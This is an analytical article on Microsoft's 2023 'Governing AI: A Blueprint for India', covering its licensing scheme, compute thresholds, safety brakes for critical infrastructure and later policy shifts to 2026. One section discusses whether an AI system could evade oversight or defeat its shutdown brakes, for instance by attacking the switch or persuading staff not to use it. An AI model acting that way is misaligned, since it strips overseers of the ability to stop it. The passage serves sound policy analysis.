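# Microsoft's "Governing AI: A Blueprint for India" (2023)

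## Where the document came from and why it was addressed to India

*Governing AI: A Blueprint for India* is a policy paper that Microsoft published in August 2023. In about fifty pages the company sets out how it thinks India should regulate artificial intelligence, describes how it polices its own AI work, and presents some Indian projects in which it has a hand. Much of the text is older than the title. On 25 May 2023 Microsoft had published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which it wrote mainly for the United States and partly in answer to a White House call for safety commitments from AI companies. The India edition keeps the five recommendations of the May blueprint, in the same order:

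1. Governments should build on safety frameworks that already exist, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
2. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, should have "safety brakes" that keep them under human control.
3. The law should assign duties according to the way the technology is built, with existing law for applications and licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them.
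4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academics and nonprofits should get access to models and computing power.
5. Governments and companies should form partnerships that use AI against the social problems new technology brings.

These proposals make up Part 1, after a foreword by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president. Part 2 is about the company. Nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time, and since July 2019 they had reviewed over 600 sensitive uses of AI. One review led Microsoft to refuse a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition on body cameras.

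Part 3 presents seven Indian case studies, all with Microsoft as supplier or partner. Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp chatbot, answers questions about 171 government programmes in 10 of India's 22 official languages. A sowing app texts farmers about when to plant. Microsoft reports that in 2017 the app reached more than 3,000 farmers and that yields rose by 10 to 30%, but gives no comparison group, so the reader cannot tell how much of the rise came from the app rather than the weather. The strictest rules in Part 1 would hardly apply to the seven projects, because none involves running a power grid or training a frontier model, except perhaps through Jugalbandi's use of ChatGPT.

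One of the two main terms in the third recommendation is "foundation model", a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data, such as billions of pages of public text, and that people can then use for many tasks. Engineers used to build a separate, smaller model for each task, such as translation, and train it on labelled examples. Microsoft's standard example of a foundation model is GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI.

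The technology stack is the set of layers between a user and the hardware. The bottom layer is the data centre with its specialised chips. The layers above it are, in order, the software that speeds up the building of large models, the trained model, the interface through which other programs reach the model, and the application that people see. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the application passes it through an interface to GPT-4, which runs in a Microsoft data centre. Microsoft wants separate legal duties for the application, model and data centre layers.

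Where each layer sits matters for India. OpenAI needed one purpose-built supercomputer to train GPT-4, but the finished model runs on less specialised machines in several countries. A country can therefore host a frontier model that it had no part in making. (The supercomputer was in Iowa. Microsoft cut the passage about the site from the India edition but left in a later reference to its "facilities in Iowa, described above".)

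### The release

Smith posted the foreword on Microsoft's blog on 23 August 2023, under the title *India's AI Opportunity*. He was visiting India for the B20, the business forum of the G20 group of large economies, which ran from 25 to 27 August. The Indian press reported the post before the forum opened. The most widely repeated passage was probably the one reflected in NewsDrum's headline, *Microsoft President says many nations will look to India's leadership*. At the forum, Smith joined the heads of IBM, Mastercard and Tata Sons for a plenary session that the Confederation of Indian Industry lists as *AI for Business and Societies* (2023).

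Two months earlier, on 29 June, Microsoft's president had made a similar trip to Brussels, where he repeated to a European audience what he had said in Washington in May (Foo, 2023, *Microsoft president goes to Europe to shape AI regulation debate*).

In Delhi, Smith also gave an interview to the Press Trust of India (PTI), the national news agency. Some prominent technologists were by then warning that AI could threaten human existence. In PTI's *Not possible to slow tech pace, answer is in safeguards* (2023), Smith said that AI needs both national and international law, but that asking developers to slow down is the wrong response. "I don't think it's really possible to slow the pace of technology," he said, arguing that the people who write laws and build safeguards should speed up instead.

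The argument relies heavily on this premise, which Smith does not defend in the interview. The premise is also hard to reconcile with his own company's paper. The licensing scheme in Part 1 would require developers to give notice of large training runs, submit to outside testing before release and pass several checkpoints along the way. Rules like these slow development, at least for the few companies they cover. Smith's real position seems to be that law may slow particular models but that nobody should ask for a general halt. That is easier to defend than the slogan, though it is also the position one would expect from a company selling the technology.

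### What India had decided by then

Very little. India had several proposals about AI in circulation, and they pointed in different directions.

The earliest proposal came from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI. On 9 March 2023 its minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, presented a slide deck in Bengaluru called *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023*. The new act would replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, which Parliament had passed before social media existed. AI was only one item in the presentation, and The Hindu reported first on "safe harbour", the rule that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The lawyers Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) write in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the ministry's presentation on AI concentrated on high-risk systems and proposed a legal and institutional framework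 for testing their quality.

Four weeks later the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, appeared to rule out regulation. In a written reply on 5 April, he told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was not considering an AI law or "regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", as PTI reported in *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). Then in May the government promised that the Digital India Act would deal strictly with high-risk AI, and expected a first draft in early June, according to Parul's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (2023).

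A commentary that PTI carried on 2 August, *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), called this a U-turn. That slightly oversimplifies events, since the outline of the act came before the April reply. The two statements can also be reconciled, because a government may rule out a law to restrain the growth of AI, as Vaishnaw did, and still want to stop certain systems from harming users, as Chandrasekhar did. But the government had not published a text showing how the two positions fitted together.

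In July 2023 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India went further than either minister, recommending an independent statutory authority for AI and binding obligations on high-risk uses that directly affect people. Of the proposals then under discussion, the recommendation came closest to the new regulator Microsoft was asking for, but the India edition does not mention it.

Parliament had, however, just passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which governs how organisations handle personal data in digital form. Smith told PTI it was "a good law". It was the only one of these measures that had become law when he arrived, and the government had not yet brought it into force.

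Microsoft presented all this as more settled than it was. The company wrote that the Digital India Act "is attempting to develop an integrated regulatory framework for AI", with the strictest requirements for the riskiest systems. No draft of the act was in circulation, which gave Microsoft an opportunity to offer its own regulatory plan. According to Mandal and Rishikaa, there was still no draft two years later.

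### The diplomatic argument

Smith also addressed India because of its international role. In the foreword he noted that India held the G20 presidency and, as he put it, the chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. India also belonged to the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia, and was taking part in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of US-led economic talks. He wrote that many countries would follow India's example on AI and that India could win support for responsible AI in the Global South.

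India's G20 presidency was a solid credential, but some of the others were weaker than they sound. India was only the incoming chair of the Global Partnership that year, while Japan held the lead post. It had also stayed out of the trade part of the Indo-Pacific talks, where members were to negotiate rules for the digital economy.

Smith wanted India to promote a multilateral framework that links national rules, so that an AI system certified as safe in one country also qualifies as safe in another. His precedent was civil aviation, where the common standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, allow an aeroplane to fly from Delhi to New York without being refitted.

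The May blueprint makes no such argument in its foreword or policy chapter. It calls for international cooperation in general terms, and the foreign partners it names, for a shared research computing resource, are Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Smith first included India in June, in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023), a chapter he wrote for his Brussels visit. It lists India and Indonesia beside the G7 countries as partners for a set of shared principles. On the same trip, he told Euronews (2023) that broad international cooperation was realistic and necessary.

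The aeroplane comparison also appears in the European version, where the plane flies from Brussels to New York, and in *Governing AI: A blueprint for the UK*, another of Microsoft's national versions, where it takes off from London. Microsoft therefore did not devise the argument for India. The European version develops it more fully. There, Smith proposed an international code under which developers would attest to the safety of their systems against agreed standards, and countries would recognise one another's findings of compliance. He also suggested new international agencies, modelled on ICAO, for the most dangerous uses. The India paper includes the comparison but not these proposals.

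### Does the aviation comparison hold?

Aviation regulation works roughly as Smith implies. ICAO's member states agree on minimum standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. National authorities, not ICAO, certify aircraft, and each state accepts the others' certificates as long as they meet the minimum. This recognition depends on the shared standard and on aircraft changing little after approval.

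The standard did not yet exist for AI in 2023, so an authority could certify very little. Microsoft conceded this gap later in the same paper. It could not yet say which models its licensing rules should cover. It called the amount of computation used in training an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and said that a better test, based on capabilities, needed more research. It also admitted that, even after rigorous testing, it had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to users.

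The product also keeps changing. Microsoft writes in Part 2 that it was changing its new Bing search engine, which runs on GPT-4, every day. An aircraft maker has to go back to the authority to change an approved design, and a similar rule for AI would either stop the daily changes or leave the certificate out of date.

The most serious difficulty is that an AI system, unlike an aeroplane, may not do the same job in Delhi as in New York. Microsoft itself says that one can often identify and test the effects of AI only in a particular application. By its figure, just 11% of Indians speak English. If an American authority tested a medical chatbot in English on American patients, its certificate would give an Indian regulator little evidence about the answers a farmer in Karnataka would get in Kannada.

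The comparison still has some merit. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can easily copy them across a border, so people will be able to get around purely national rules. Findings about whether a data centre is secure, or whether a model can help someone build a weapon, would also largely apply in other countries. Common minimum standards therefore make sense for models and data centres, and countries could reasonably accept one another's tests. The case is much weaker for applications, where people encounter AI directly.

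Smith does not discuss the disadvantages of recognition for a country in India's position. The frontier models that Microsoft names, GPT-4 and Claude, come from American companies, so India would mostly have been accepting other countries' certificates. Microsoft would have needed fewer approvals to sell the same product in more countries.

### What the G20 agreed

The G20 leaders met in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September 2023, two weeks after Smith's visit. The G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration has one paragraph on AI. It lists matters that "must be addressed", including safety, human oversight, transparency and regulation. The leaders reaffirm the G20's 2019 AI principles and commit to share information on using AI in the digital economy, pursue a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that also takes account of the risks, and promote responsible AI for the UN's development goals. They also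 promise cooperation and "further discussions" on international governance for AI. The paragraph contains nothing on certification, licensing or mutual recognition.

The G20 leaders went a good deal further on crypto-assets than on AI, so the nature of summit texts does not fully explain how they handled AI. They were divided over the war in Ukraine, and Daily Excelsior's *G20 New Delhi Declaration* describes their agreement on any declaration at all as a victory for India. Yet three paragraphs before the passage on AI, the declaration endorses high-level recommendations on regulating and supervising crypto-assets, and asks for consistent application worldwide so that firms cannot shop around for the laxest rules. The Financial Stability Board, an existing international body, had drafted those recommendations. The leaders had no such body to turn to on AI, and they did not ask for one.

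## Licensing the most capable models and their data centres

The third recommendation is the longest in the India edition and the only one that would require a developer to get a government's permission to release a model. A new regulator would oversee the licences for models and data centres.

### What each layer would owe

Microsoft wants governments to regulate AI applications by enforcing the laws they already have. A company that breaks the law would be equally liable whether or not it used AI. Regulators would need AI experts, and Microsoft suggests that they also use generative AI in their own work. Its examples include two of its own Copilot products.

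Highly capable models are different because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do, and some abilities appear only at large scale. The licence would require the developer to tell the regulator before a large training run, then assess the model for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities. The developer's own staff and outside experts would test the model before release. Afterwards the developer would keep monitoring it to check that the safeguards work and that people remain in control.

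How widely a developer could deploy a model would depend partly on how well "users, regulators, and other stakeholders" could manage the remaining risk. Microsoft does not discuss what this means for India. A country whose regulator has few AI specialists would have a reason to allow only narrow uses of a model that Americans use freely. That fits poorly with Smith's hope that a certificate from one country will be accepted in another.

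The text and the accompanying chart also differ on whether developing a model requires a licence. The text requires one "to develop or deploy" a highly capable model, but in the chart a developer meets safety requirements before release and then gets a licence for deployment only. A laboratory therefore cannot tell whether it needs permission to start a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars or only has to announce it.

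The data centre licence is meant to make the model licence enforceable. Model weights cross borders easily, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that inspectors can find. To qualify for a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and "potentially export control compliance". It would then have to guard the models against theft, exchange information about threats with developers and the regulator, and help to enforce export controls. Microsoft does not say which country's export controls it means. The main controls on advanced AI chips in 2023 were American, so an Indian licence could have obliged Indian operators to help carry out US policy.

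The wording is also unclear about which data centres would need a licence. The text covers those used for the "testing or deployment" of highly capable models, while the chart has "training and deployment". "Testing", which appears in both editions, is probably a slip for "training", since the preceding sentence refers to data centres where models are "developed and deployed". Read literally, the text would exempt a facility that only trains models, which is the kind a regulator would most want to examine.

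### Know your cloud, know your customer

Banks must verify who their customers are, judge how risky they are and watch their transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft adapts these rules to AI. The developer of a powerful model would have to "know the cloud" by running it in a licensed data centre. The data centre operator would "know the customer" by finding out, in sensitive cases, who is using the model. Microsoft also suggests requiring operators to tell the regulator about any use of computing power large enough to look like a major training run.

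The May blueprint is clearer about who does the checking. Its foreword assigns this to whichever company deals directly with the customer, whether that is the model developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. Smith cut that sentence when he shortened the foreword for India. The Indian paper mentions the cloud operator and says the details need "more thought and discussion".

Under the reporting rule, a cloud company that also sells AI products, as Microsoft does, would monitor its rivals' training runs for the government. Neither edition discusses the commercial implications or proposes a rule on what the company may do with the information.

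The United States tried part of the idea. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models with potential for malicious use. An Indian company renting American chips would have counted as a foreign customer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

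### Four cases

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that India had adopted the scheme and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Microsoft proposes no figure.

Under Microsoft's proposal, a Bengaluru start-up that built a loan adviser using GPT-4 through an API would not need a licence. It would have to obey the same lending, consumer and data protection laws as a firm whose clerks give the advice. If loan advice counts as a sensitive use, its cloud provider might ask it to identify itself. Microsoft does not say who pays when the fault lies in GPT-4 itself, only that responsibilities are "often shared or even distributed". It also does not say whether the start-up would need a licence if it retrained the model on its own data and gave it new abilities.

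An Indian laboratory that trains a model for Hindi and Tamil with a hundredth of the threshold amount has no obligations to the regulator and may publish the weights. The licensing rules do not apply even if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, although the law on applications still covers anyone who misuses it.

A second laboratory planning a training run above the threshold would have to give notice, assess the risks, let outsiders test the model and monitor it after release. If it owns its chips, it would also need a data centre licence. But Microsoft names no Indian licensing body, so the laboratory would have nobody to notify. It also could not tell how long approval would take, how to appeal against a refusal, or what penalty it would face for going ahead without approval.

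In the most realistic case for India, the model is foreign. If an American company serves it from a data centre in Pune, the operator clearly needs an Indian licence, because both versions of the rule cover deployment. The model presumably needs one too, unless India accepts an American approval. But the company could also serve Indian users from Singapore. The developer, the weights and the chips would then all be outside India, and Microsoft does not explain what an Indian regulator could do. The US government would also keep its own power over the model. For example, an Indian licence would not have kept two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, running in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control law to withdraw them worldwide, as Stan (2026) reports in *Brad Smith*.

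### What Microsoft changed for India

The edits to this recommendation are mostly substitutions. The May blueprint says that the US Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration will need AI experts. The India edition instead names the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), whose name it gets slightly wrong, and the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA). It also replaces a reference to the US Constitution and Bill of Rights with a sentence about Indian policy reviews on privacy, telecoms and AI. In an example of a model that could write a speech in the style of Franklin Roosevelt, it changes his name to "a famous historical figure".

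Microsoft added one substantive paragraph, on the Digital India Act and the new data protection law. In it, Microsoft also praises Japan's "agile regulation" and credits the Japanese government with a white paper, though Microsoft itself says the ruling party wrote it.

The India edition also omits Microsoft's best example of the rule for applications. In May, Microsoft had explained the rule with a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. The law forbids the bank to discriminate by race or gender, so the bank must make sure that its AI does not. The India edition could have replaced this example with the Reserve Bank of India's 2003 fair practices code, which told lenders not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion. Without such an example, the claim that existing law is enough "in many areas" is only an assertion, and nearly all Indian companies would be working in the applications layer.

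The licensing passages are almost unchanged from the US version, except that "the United States Congress" replaces "last week". They rely mainly on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked the US Congress for a licensing regime in May 2023. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Altman was addressing a foreign legislature about American law. An Indian official might have wanted to know which ministry would issue the licences, or whether that should fall to the independent authority that India's telecom regulator had recommended a month before the paper appeared.

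### Where to draw the line

The scheme depends on which models count as highly capable. Microsoft suggests starting with a compute threshold and replacing it "in short order" with one based on what models can do.

A major advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it begins. The standard AI chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and might sustain 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore occupy 25,000 chips for nearly four months, which a data centre operator would notice.

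But Microsoft expected better algorithms to produce the same abilities with less computing, so that any fixed number would go out of date. Lawmakers chose fixed numbers all the same:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents; above $500 million in revenue, also publish a safety framework |
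| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws requires developers to get a licence before release or licenses data centres. They adopt the part of Microsoft's scheme that gives governments information, but not the advance veto. The European law comes closest to the two-step plan. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure.

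The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, GPT-4, Microsoft's standard example of a model that needs a licence, is above the European threshold but below both American ones.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the trend in training results for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the detail that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. In the illustration above, a laboratory could have trained any of the Claude models below that figure in India, in an unlicensed data centre, without telling anyone.

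A later stage of training apparently doesn't account for the missing operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. California's law also counts that stage, so the comparison is fair. backslashN thought the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. The same worry applies to Microsoft's data centre licences, because more buildings can produce a dangerous model if it needs less computing.

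Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, was less alarmed. Anthropic had said "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computing. Nesov guessed that recent efficiency gains would let a developer match the first Fable 5 with about a third of the original computing, which is still roughly 10^26 operations. If those numbers are right, the control point has weakened but still exists, and a regulator could respond by lowering the threshold. The regulator would have to keep lowering it, though, and doing so would bring in more developers, including some whose models are harmless.

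The obvious alternative is the capability threshold that Microsoft ultimately wanted. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, a difficulty the company does not mention. A rule based purely on capabilities could therefore govern a model's release, but it could not require the developer to give notice before training. A workable scheme would probably keep a low compute threshold for notice and use capability tests for release.

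AI companies have begun to discuss a measure that falls between the two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would commit not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. Loss measures the result of training, however much computing power was used, so better algorithms do not undermine a limit on loss the way they undermine a limit on computing power. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees three drawbacks to basing limits on loss. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do.

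### Who gains from a licence

Critics of licensing in 2023 objected that it would protect the companies asking for it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that training was becoming too cheap for licences to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. They argued that licences would instead concentrate the market, leaving many products dependent on a few models and therefore sharing the same flaws. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that developers cannot guarantee a general-purpose model is safe because they cannot control every use. Strict rules on development would therefore reserve the best models for a few large organisations, Howard argued, and governments should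 regulate use instead.

Businesses also disagreed about licensing. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM and one of Smith's fellow speakers in Delhi, urged Congress in September 2023 not to create a licensing regime. IBM had its own interest in opposing one, since it was building products on open models.

Microsoft answers that the rules would cover only a "small number" of models, and that a developer could choose from several licensed data centres or qualify its own. These are decent replies to part of the objection. A company that can pay for 25,000 chips could also afford a risk assessment, and Microsoft would itself take on real duties.

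The licensing proposals do less for smaller cloud companies. An Indian operator could not host the most valuable models until it met the security standards, while Microsoft could spread the cost of meeting those standards over data centres around the world. Microsoft also offers to help governments define the licensing threshold and the licence conditions. Governments need the expertise, particularly as Anthropic has said that outsiders have tended to overestimate how much computing its models use. But Microsoft would be helping to decide which of its competitors need a licence.

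Open models face a worse problem than cost, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot confine the model to licensed data centres, monitor it everywhere or know its customers. The scheme therefore amounts to a ban on open release above the threshold, although Microsoft never says so and speaks warmly of "smaller open-source AI models". How much this matters again depends on where the threshold is set. Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, by its own account. It could have published the model under a threshold at the Californian level, but not at the European level. Microsoft had interests on both sides, since Meta had named it the preferred partner for the open Llama 2 in July 2023, a month before the India edition.

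A serious argument for restricting open release of the most capable models is that nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are public. In the India edition, Microsoft neither makes this argument nor defends the drawbacks of such a restriction.

### Did Microsoft keep asking for licences?

Microsoft has not supported licensing consistently since the paper was published. In November 2024 Smith and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, signed a joint statement with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They asked that regulation focus on how people apply and misuse AI, and they defended open-source models. Howard had made a similar argument against licensing. In May 2025 Altman, whose testimony the India edition relies on, told a Senate committee that a European-style system of prior government approval would be "disastrous". Smith testified at the same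 hearing, and his written testimony dealt mainly with infrastructure, skills and exports.

By the summer of 2026, Smith was again asking for firmer rules. The American government had begun to intervene without a licensing law. After it withdrew Anthropic's models, it pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. According to Stan, Smith thought the government was right to act on the Anthropic risk but objected to its method as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". His objection is a better commercial argument for licensing than any in the India edition, because a company can at least plan around a published procedure.

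In October Smith told the BBC that AI was subject to fewer safety rules than a carton of milk, and he proposed three measures (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). One is an emergency brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. Another is a legal duty for companies to write incident reports and to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. The third, which he called the most important, concerns whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release. He said voluntary pledges were no longer enough, and he repeated the call for "real and effective safety standards" to reporters in Dublin (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*).

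A company that may not release a model until a government evaluator approves it needs, in effect, a licence to deploy, so the central part of the 2023 proposal has returned. The three measures do not include a licence to train models or a separate licence for data centres. The old suspicion about motives has also returned. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, a Reuters report on the BBC interview, notes a debate over whether executives who want AI development to slow down are seeking rules that preserve their firms' lead.

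Smith has changed which country he wants to lead since the India edition. In 2026 he chose Britain, because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models before release. The institute does this under voluntary agreements with the developers. As quoted in The Jerusalem Post, Britain's AI minister said only that the government would consider regulating advanced models if the current system proved insufficient.

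## Safety brakes, risk standards, transparency and partnerships

The emergency brake that Smith described to the BBC in 2026 goes back to the second recommendation of both blueprints. Microsoft wants the law to require safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems, emergency response and city traffic. It compares them to the safety brake on an elevator. People thought elevators were too dangerous until 1854, when Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own elevator in front of a New York crowd and the brake caught the car.

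### Which systems need brakes

Most of the AI in a power company would not need a brake. Microsoft treats office software and customer service agents as low risk, and suggests starting with systems that meet four criteria:

- They make decisions or take actions that affect large networks.
- They handle or direct physical inputs and outputs.
- They work autonomously or semi-autonomously.
- They could cause physical, economic or environmental harm on a large scale.

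The criteria are joined by "and", so a system apparently has to meet all four. AI that settles payments between banks might therefore not need a brake, because it controls nothing physical, even though its failure could do great economic harm. "Semi-autonomously" is also vague. If software recommends hundreds of valve settings in a shift and an engineer approves each one with a click, the engineer is formally in charge but probably isn't checking much, and it is unclear whether the software needs a brake. Microsoft offered the list only as a starting point for discussion.

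The government would define this class of systems. Developers would then have to build in brakes, so that a system can detect its own unintended behaviour and disengage or shut down. Operators would have to test and monitor the system where they use it. The system could run only on licensed infrastructure, whose operator must be able to step in if the application's own controls fail. A power company, like a model developer, could get a licence for its own data centre.

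In the foreword to the May blueprint, Smith made operators responsible for building safety brakes, while the policy chapters of both editions make developers responsible. The difference matters in India, where the Indian operator of a power grid may well use AI built by an American developer.

### An illustration: balancing a regional grid

A hypothetical example, more specific than any Microsoft offers, is an AI system that balances electricity supply and demand at the control centre for one of India's five power regions. The system monitors the grid's frequency, which falls below 50 hertz when demand exceeds supply, and instructs power stations to raise or lower their output. If it does this without waiting for approval, it meets all four criteria. The possible harm is large. About 600 million people lost power when India's northern and eastern grids collapsed in July 2012.

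The government would put the balancing system on its list, but not the chatbot that answers billing complaints. The developer might then limit how much the AI can change a station's output in one minute, and make it give up control when its forecasts drift from the meter readings.

The elevator comparison is a poor guide here because stopping an elevator makes it safe, while demand on a power grid keeps changing after the grid loses its controller. The brake would have to pass control within seconds to older software or to engineers who have kept up their skills. Microsoft asks for a system that can "disengage or deactivate" but does not discuss what takes over.

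The control centre would rehearse the handover and test the AI on conditions in its region, such as an evening when solar output fades as households turn on their lights. Microsoft wants it to be "provable" that people can stay in control at all times. Engineers can prove that a switch cuts a connection, but in 2023 they had no way to prove how a large AI model would behave in every situation. A regulator would have had to accept proof about the switch and the backup instead.

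The licensed data centre would hold a second switch. This would help if the first one failed, but the data centre's staff see servers and network traffic, not the state of the grid. They might cut off the AI in the middle of a correct response to an emergency. Microsoft expects "close and regular coordination" between the operator, the infrastructure provider and the regulator, but doesn't say who decides when they disagree.

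Indian electricity law settles part of this. Under the Electricity Act of 2003, each regional load despatch centre controls its grid in real time, and everyone connected with operating the power system must obey its directions. The centre's staff could therefore order the AI off, and could arguably overrule the data centre as well. The government can also direct the centre to take measures that keep the supply stable.

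The engineers at the power stations have much less freedom. A generating company that disputes a direction can go to the electricity commission, but it must comply while it waits for a decision and can be fined up to 1.5 million rupees if it doesn't. If the AI sent a bad instruction in the centre's name, the people best placed to notice would have a legal reason to carry it out. Only a reading of existing Indian law shows that a law on safety brakes would need to exempt them from the duty to comply.

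### The Indian law that Microsoft left out

In May, Microsoft had linked its proposal to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, which has identified 16 critical sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. Microsoft cut this passage from the India edition without replacing it, although it found Indian counterparts for the American drug and aviation regulators a few pages later. CISA's list is still in the India edition's bibliography, as is an article about the size of Indonesia's AI market, which makes the adaptation look hasty.

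India had a law and an agency that would have suited the paper's proposal for safety brakes. Section 70 of the Information Technology Act, reproduced in the Income Tax Department's *Protected system*, defines critical information infrastructure as any computer resource whose loss would have a "debilitating impact on national security, economy, public health or safety". The government can declare a computer that affects such infrastructure a "protected system", and anyone who gains or attempts unauthorised access to it faces up to ten years in prison.

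Section 70A provides for a national agency to protect this infrastructure. Since January 2014 that has been the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC), a unit of the National Technical Research Organisation, an intelligence agency. NCIIPC advises operators, identifies critical systems for the government to approve, and develops methods for auditing them. The operator keeps the basic responsibility for protection. But if there is a threat, NCIIPC may demand information and give directions, so it too might be able to order the grid's AI to be switched off.

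NCIIPC's *Guidelines for Identification of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2019) explain how an organisation can identify its critical computers. The organisation first estimates how much the country would suffer if the organisation's systems failed, considering how many customers and how large an area it serves, how soon the harm would become serious, and which other sectors would fail too. It then makes the same estimate for each of its business or industrial processes. The computers that support the critical processes, including those that run machinery, count as critical infrastructure. A regional grid's control system would be an obvious candidate.

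For its first step, Microsoft could have proposed that the government start with the computers it had already declared critical and identify which of them AI controls.

The proposal would also have filled a gap in Indian law, because the existing rules mainly concern attacks and outages. An AI system that the control centre has itself put in charge is not an intruder, and the guidelines consider how much harm follows when a computer stops, not how much it might do while running. The regime still centres on security. Designation brings duties such as security guidelines, audits and risk assessments, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. A requirement for brakes would have been a natural addition to these duties, and a much more useful proposal to an Indian official than a general call to define high-risk systems.

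### Could an AI system defeat its brakes?

Microsoft raises the objection that a system more capable than people might override its safety brakes, or predict how its operators will respond and work around them. In reply, it cites the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit that tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that neither could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down.

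Microsoft's source was *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), from the team that ran the tests, later renamed METR. Barnes, who led the team, summarised the work more cautiously. The team tested whether a model could gain resources and evade people on its own. They did not think current systems were capable enough to pose very large risks, but warned that this "could change quickly". They had worked with early versions of GPT-4, not the version OpenAI released.

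Those results no longer describe current models. Microsoft warns in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that AI agents can increase the risk of losing effective control.

Even in 2023 this answer did not address the objection, which was about future systems. A government that writes rules for a power grid expects them to last for decades. Microsoft conceded that more testing was needed and referred the reader to its licensing scheme. Its own fourth step contained a better answer, since a switch outside the AI system does not depend on the system's cooperation. That answer is only partial, because a capable system might attack the switch over the network or persuade staff not to use it. But a government can act on it by keeping the switch off the network and giving staff clear rules for when to use it.

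### From an executive order to general advice

The first recommendation is based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework's four parts are called govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible for its AI, works out what could go wrong, tests for it and acts on the results.

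In May, Microsoft wanted the US president to issue an executive order requiring some government suppliers to attest that they met a minimum version of this framework. The order would cover suppliers of AI that can affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. A new office at NIST could set the minimum, the White House budget office would instruct the agencies, and standard contract terms would follow. Self-attestation is a fairly weak check because suppliers vouch for themselves, but the plan was specific enough for officials to start work on it immediately.

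In the Indian version, the plan became a suggestion that governments "could explore" adding such requirements to their purchasing rules. Microsoft names no ministry or legal instrument and no longer mentions attestation. The Government e-Marketplace, the portal through which Indian ministries buy goods and services, would have been an obvious place to start. The recommendation also no longer includes Microsoft's promise that experts independent of the product team would try to break high-risk systems before release.

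For Indian readers, Microsoft cites the national AI strategy of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and says the strategy builds on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It also mentions a draft report from a MeitY committee and India's effort to align its AI standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These references show that the Indian government was already familiar with risk management, but they don't include guidance on what a purchasing officer should write in a contract.

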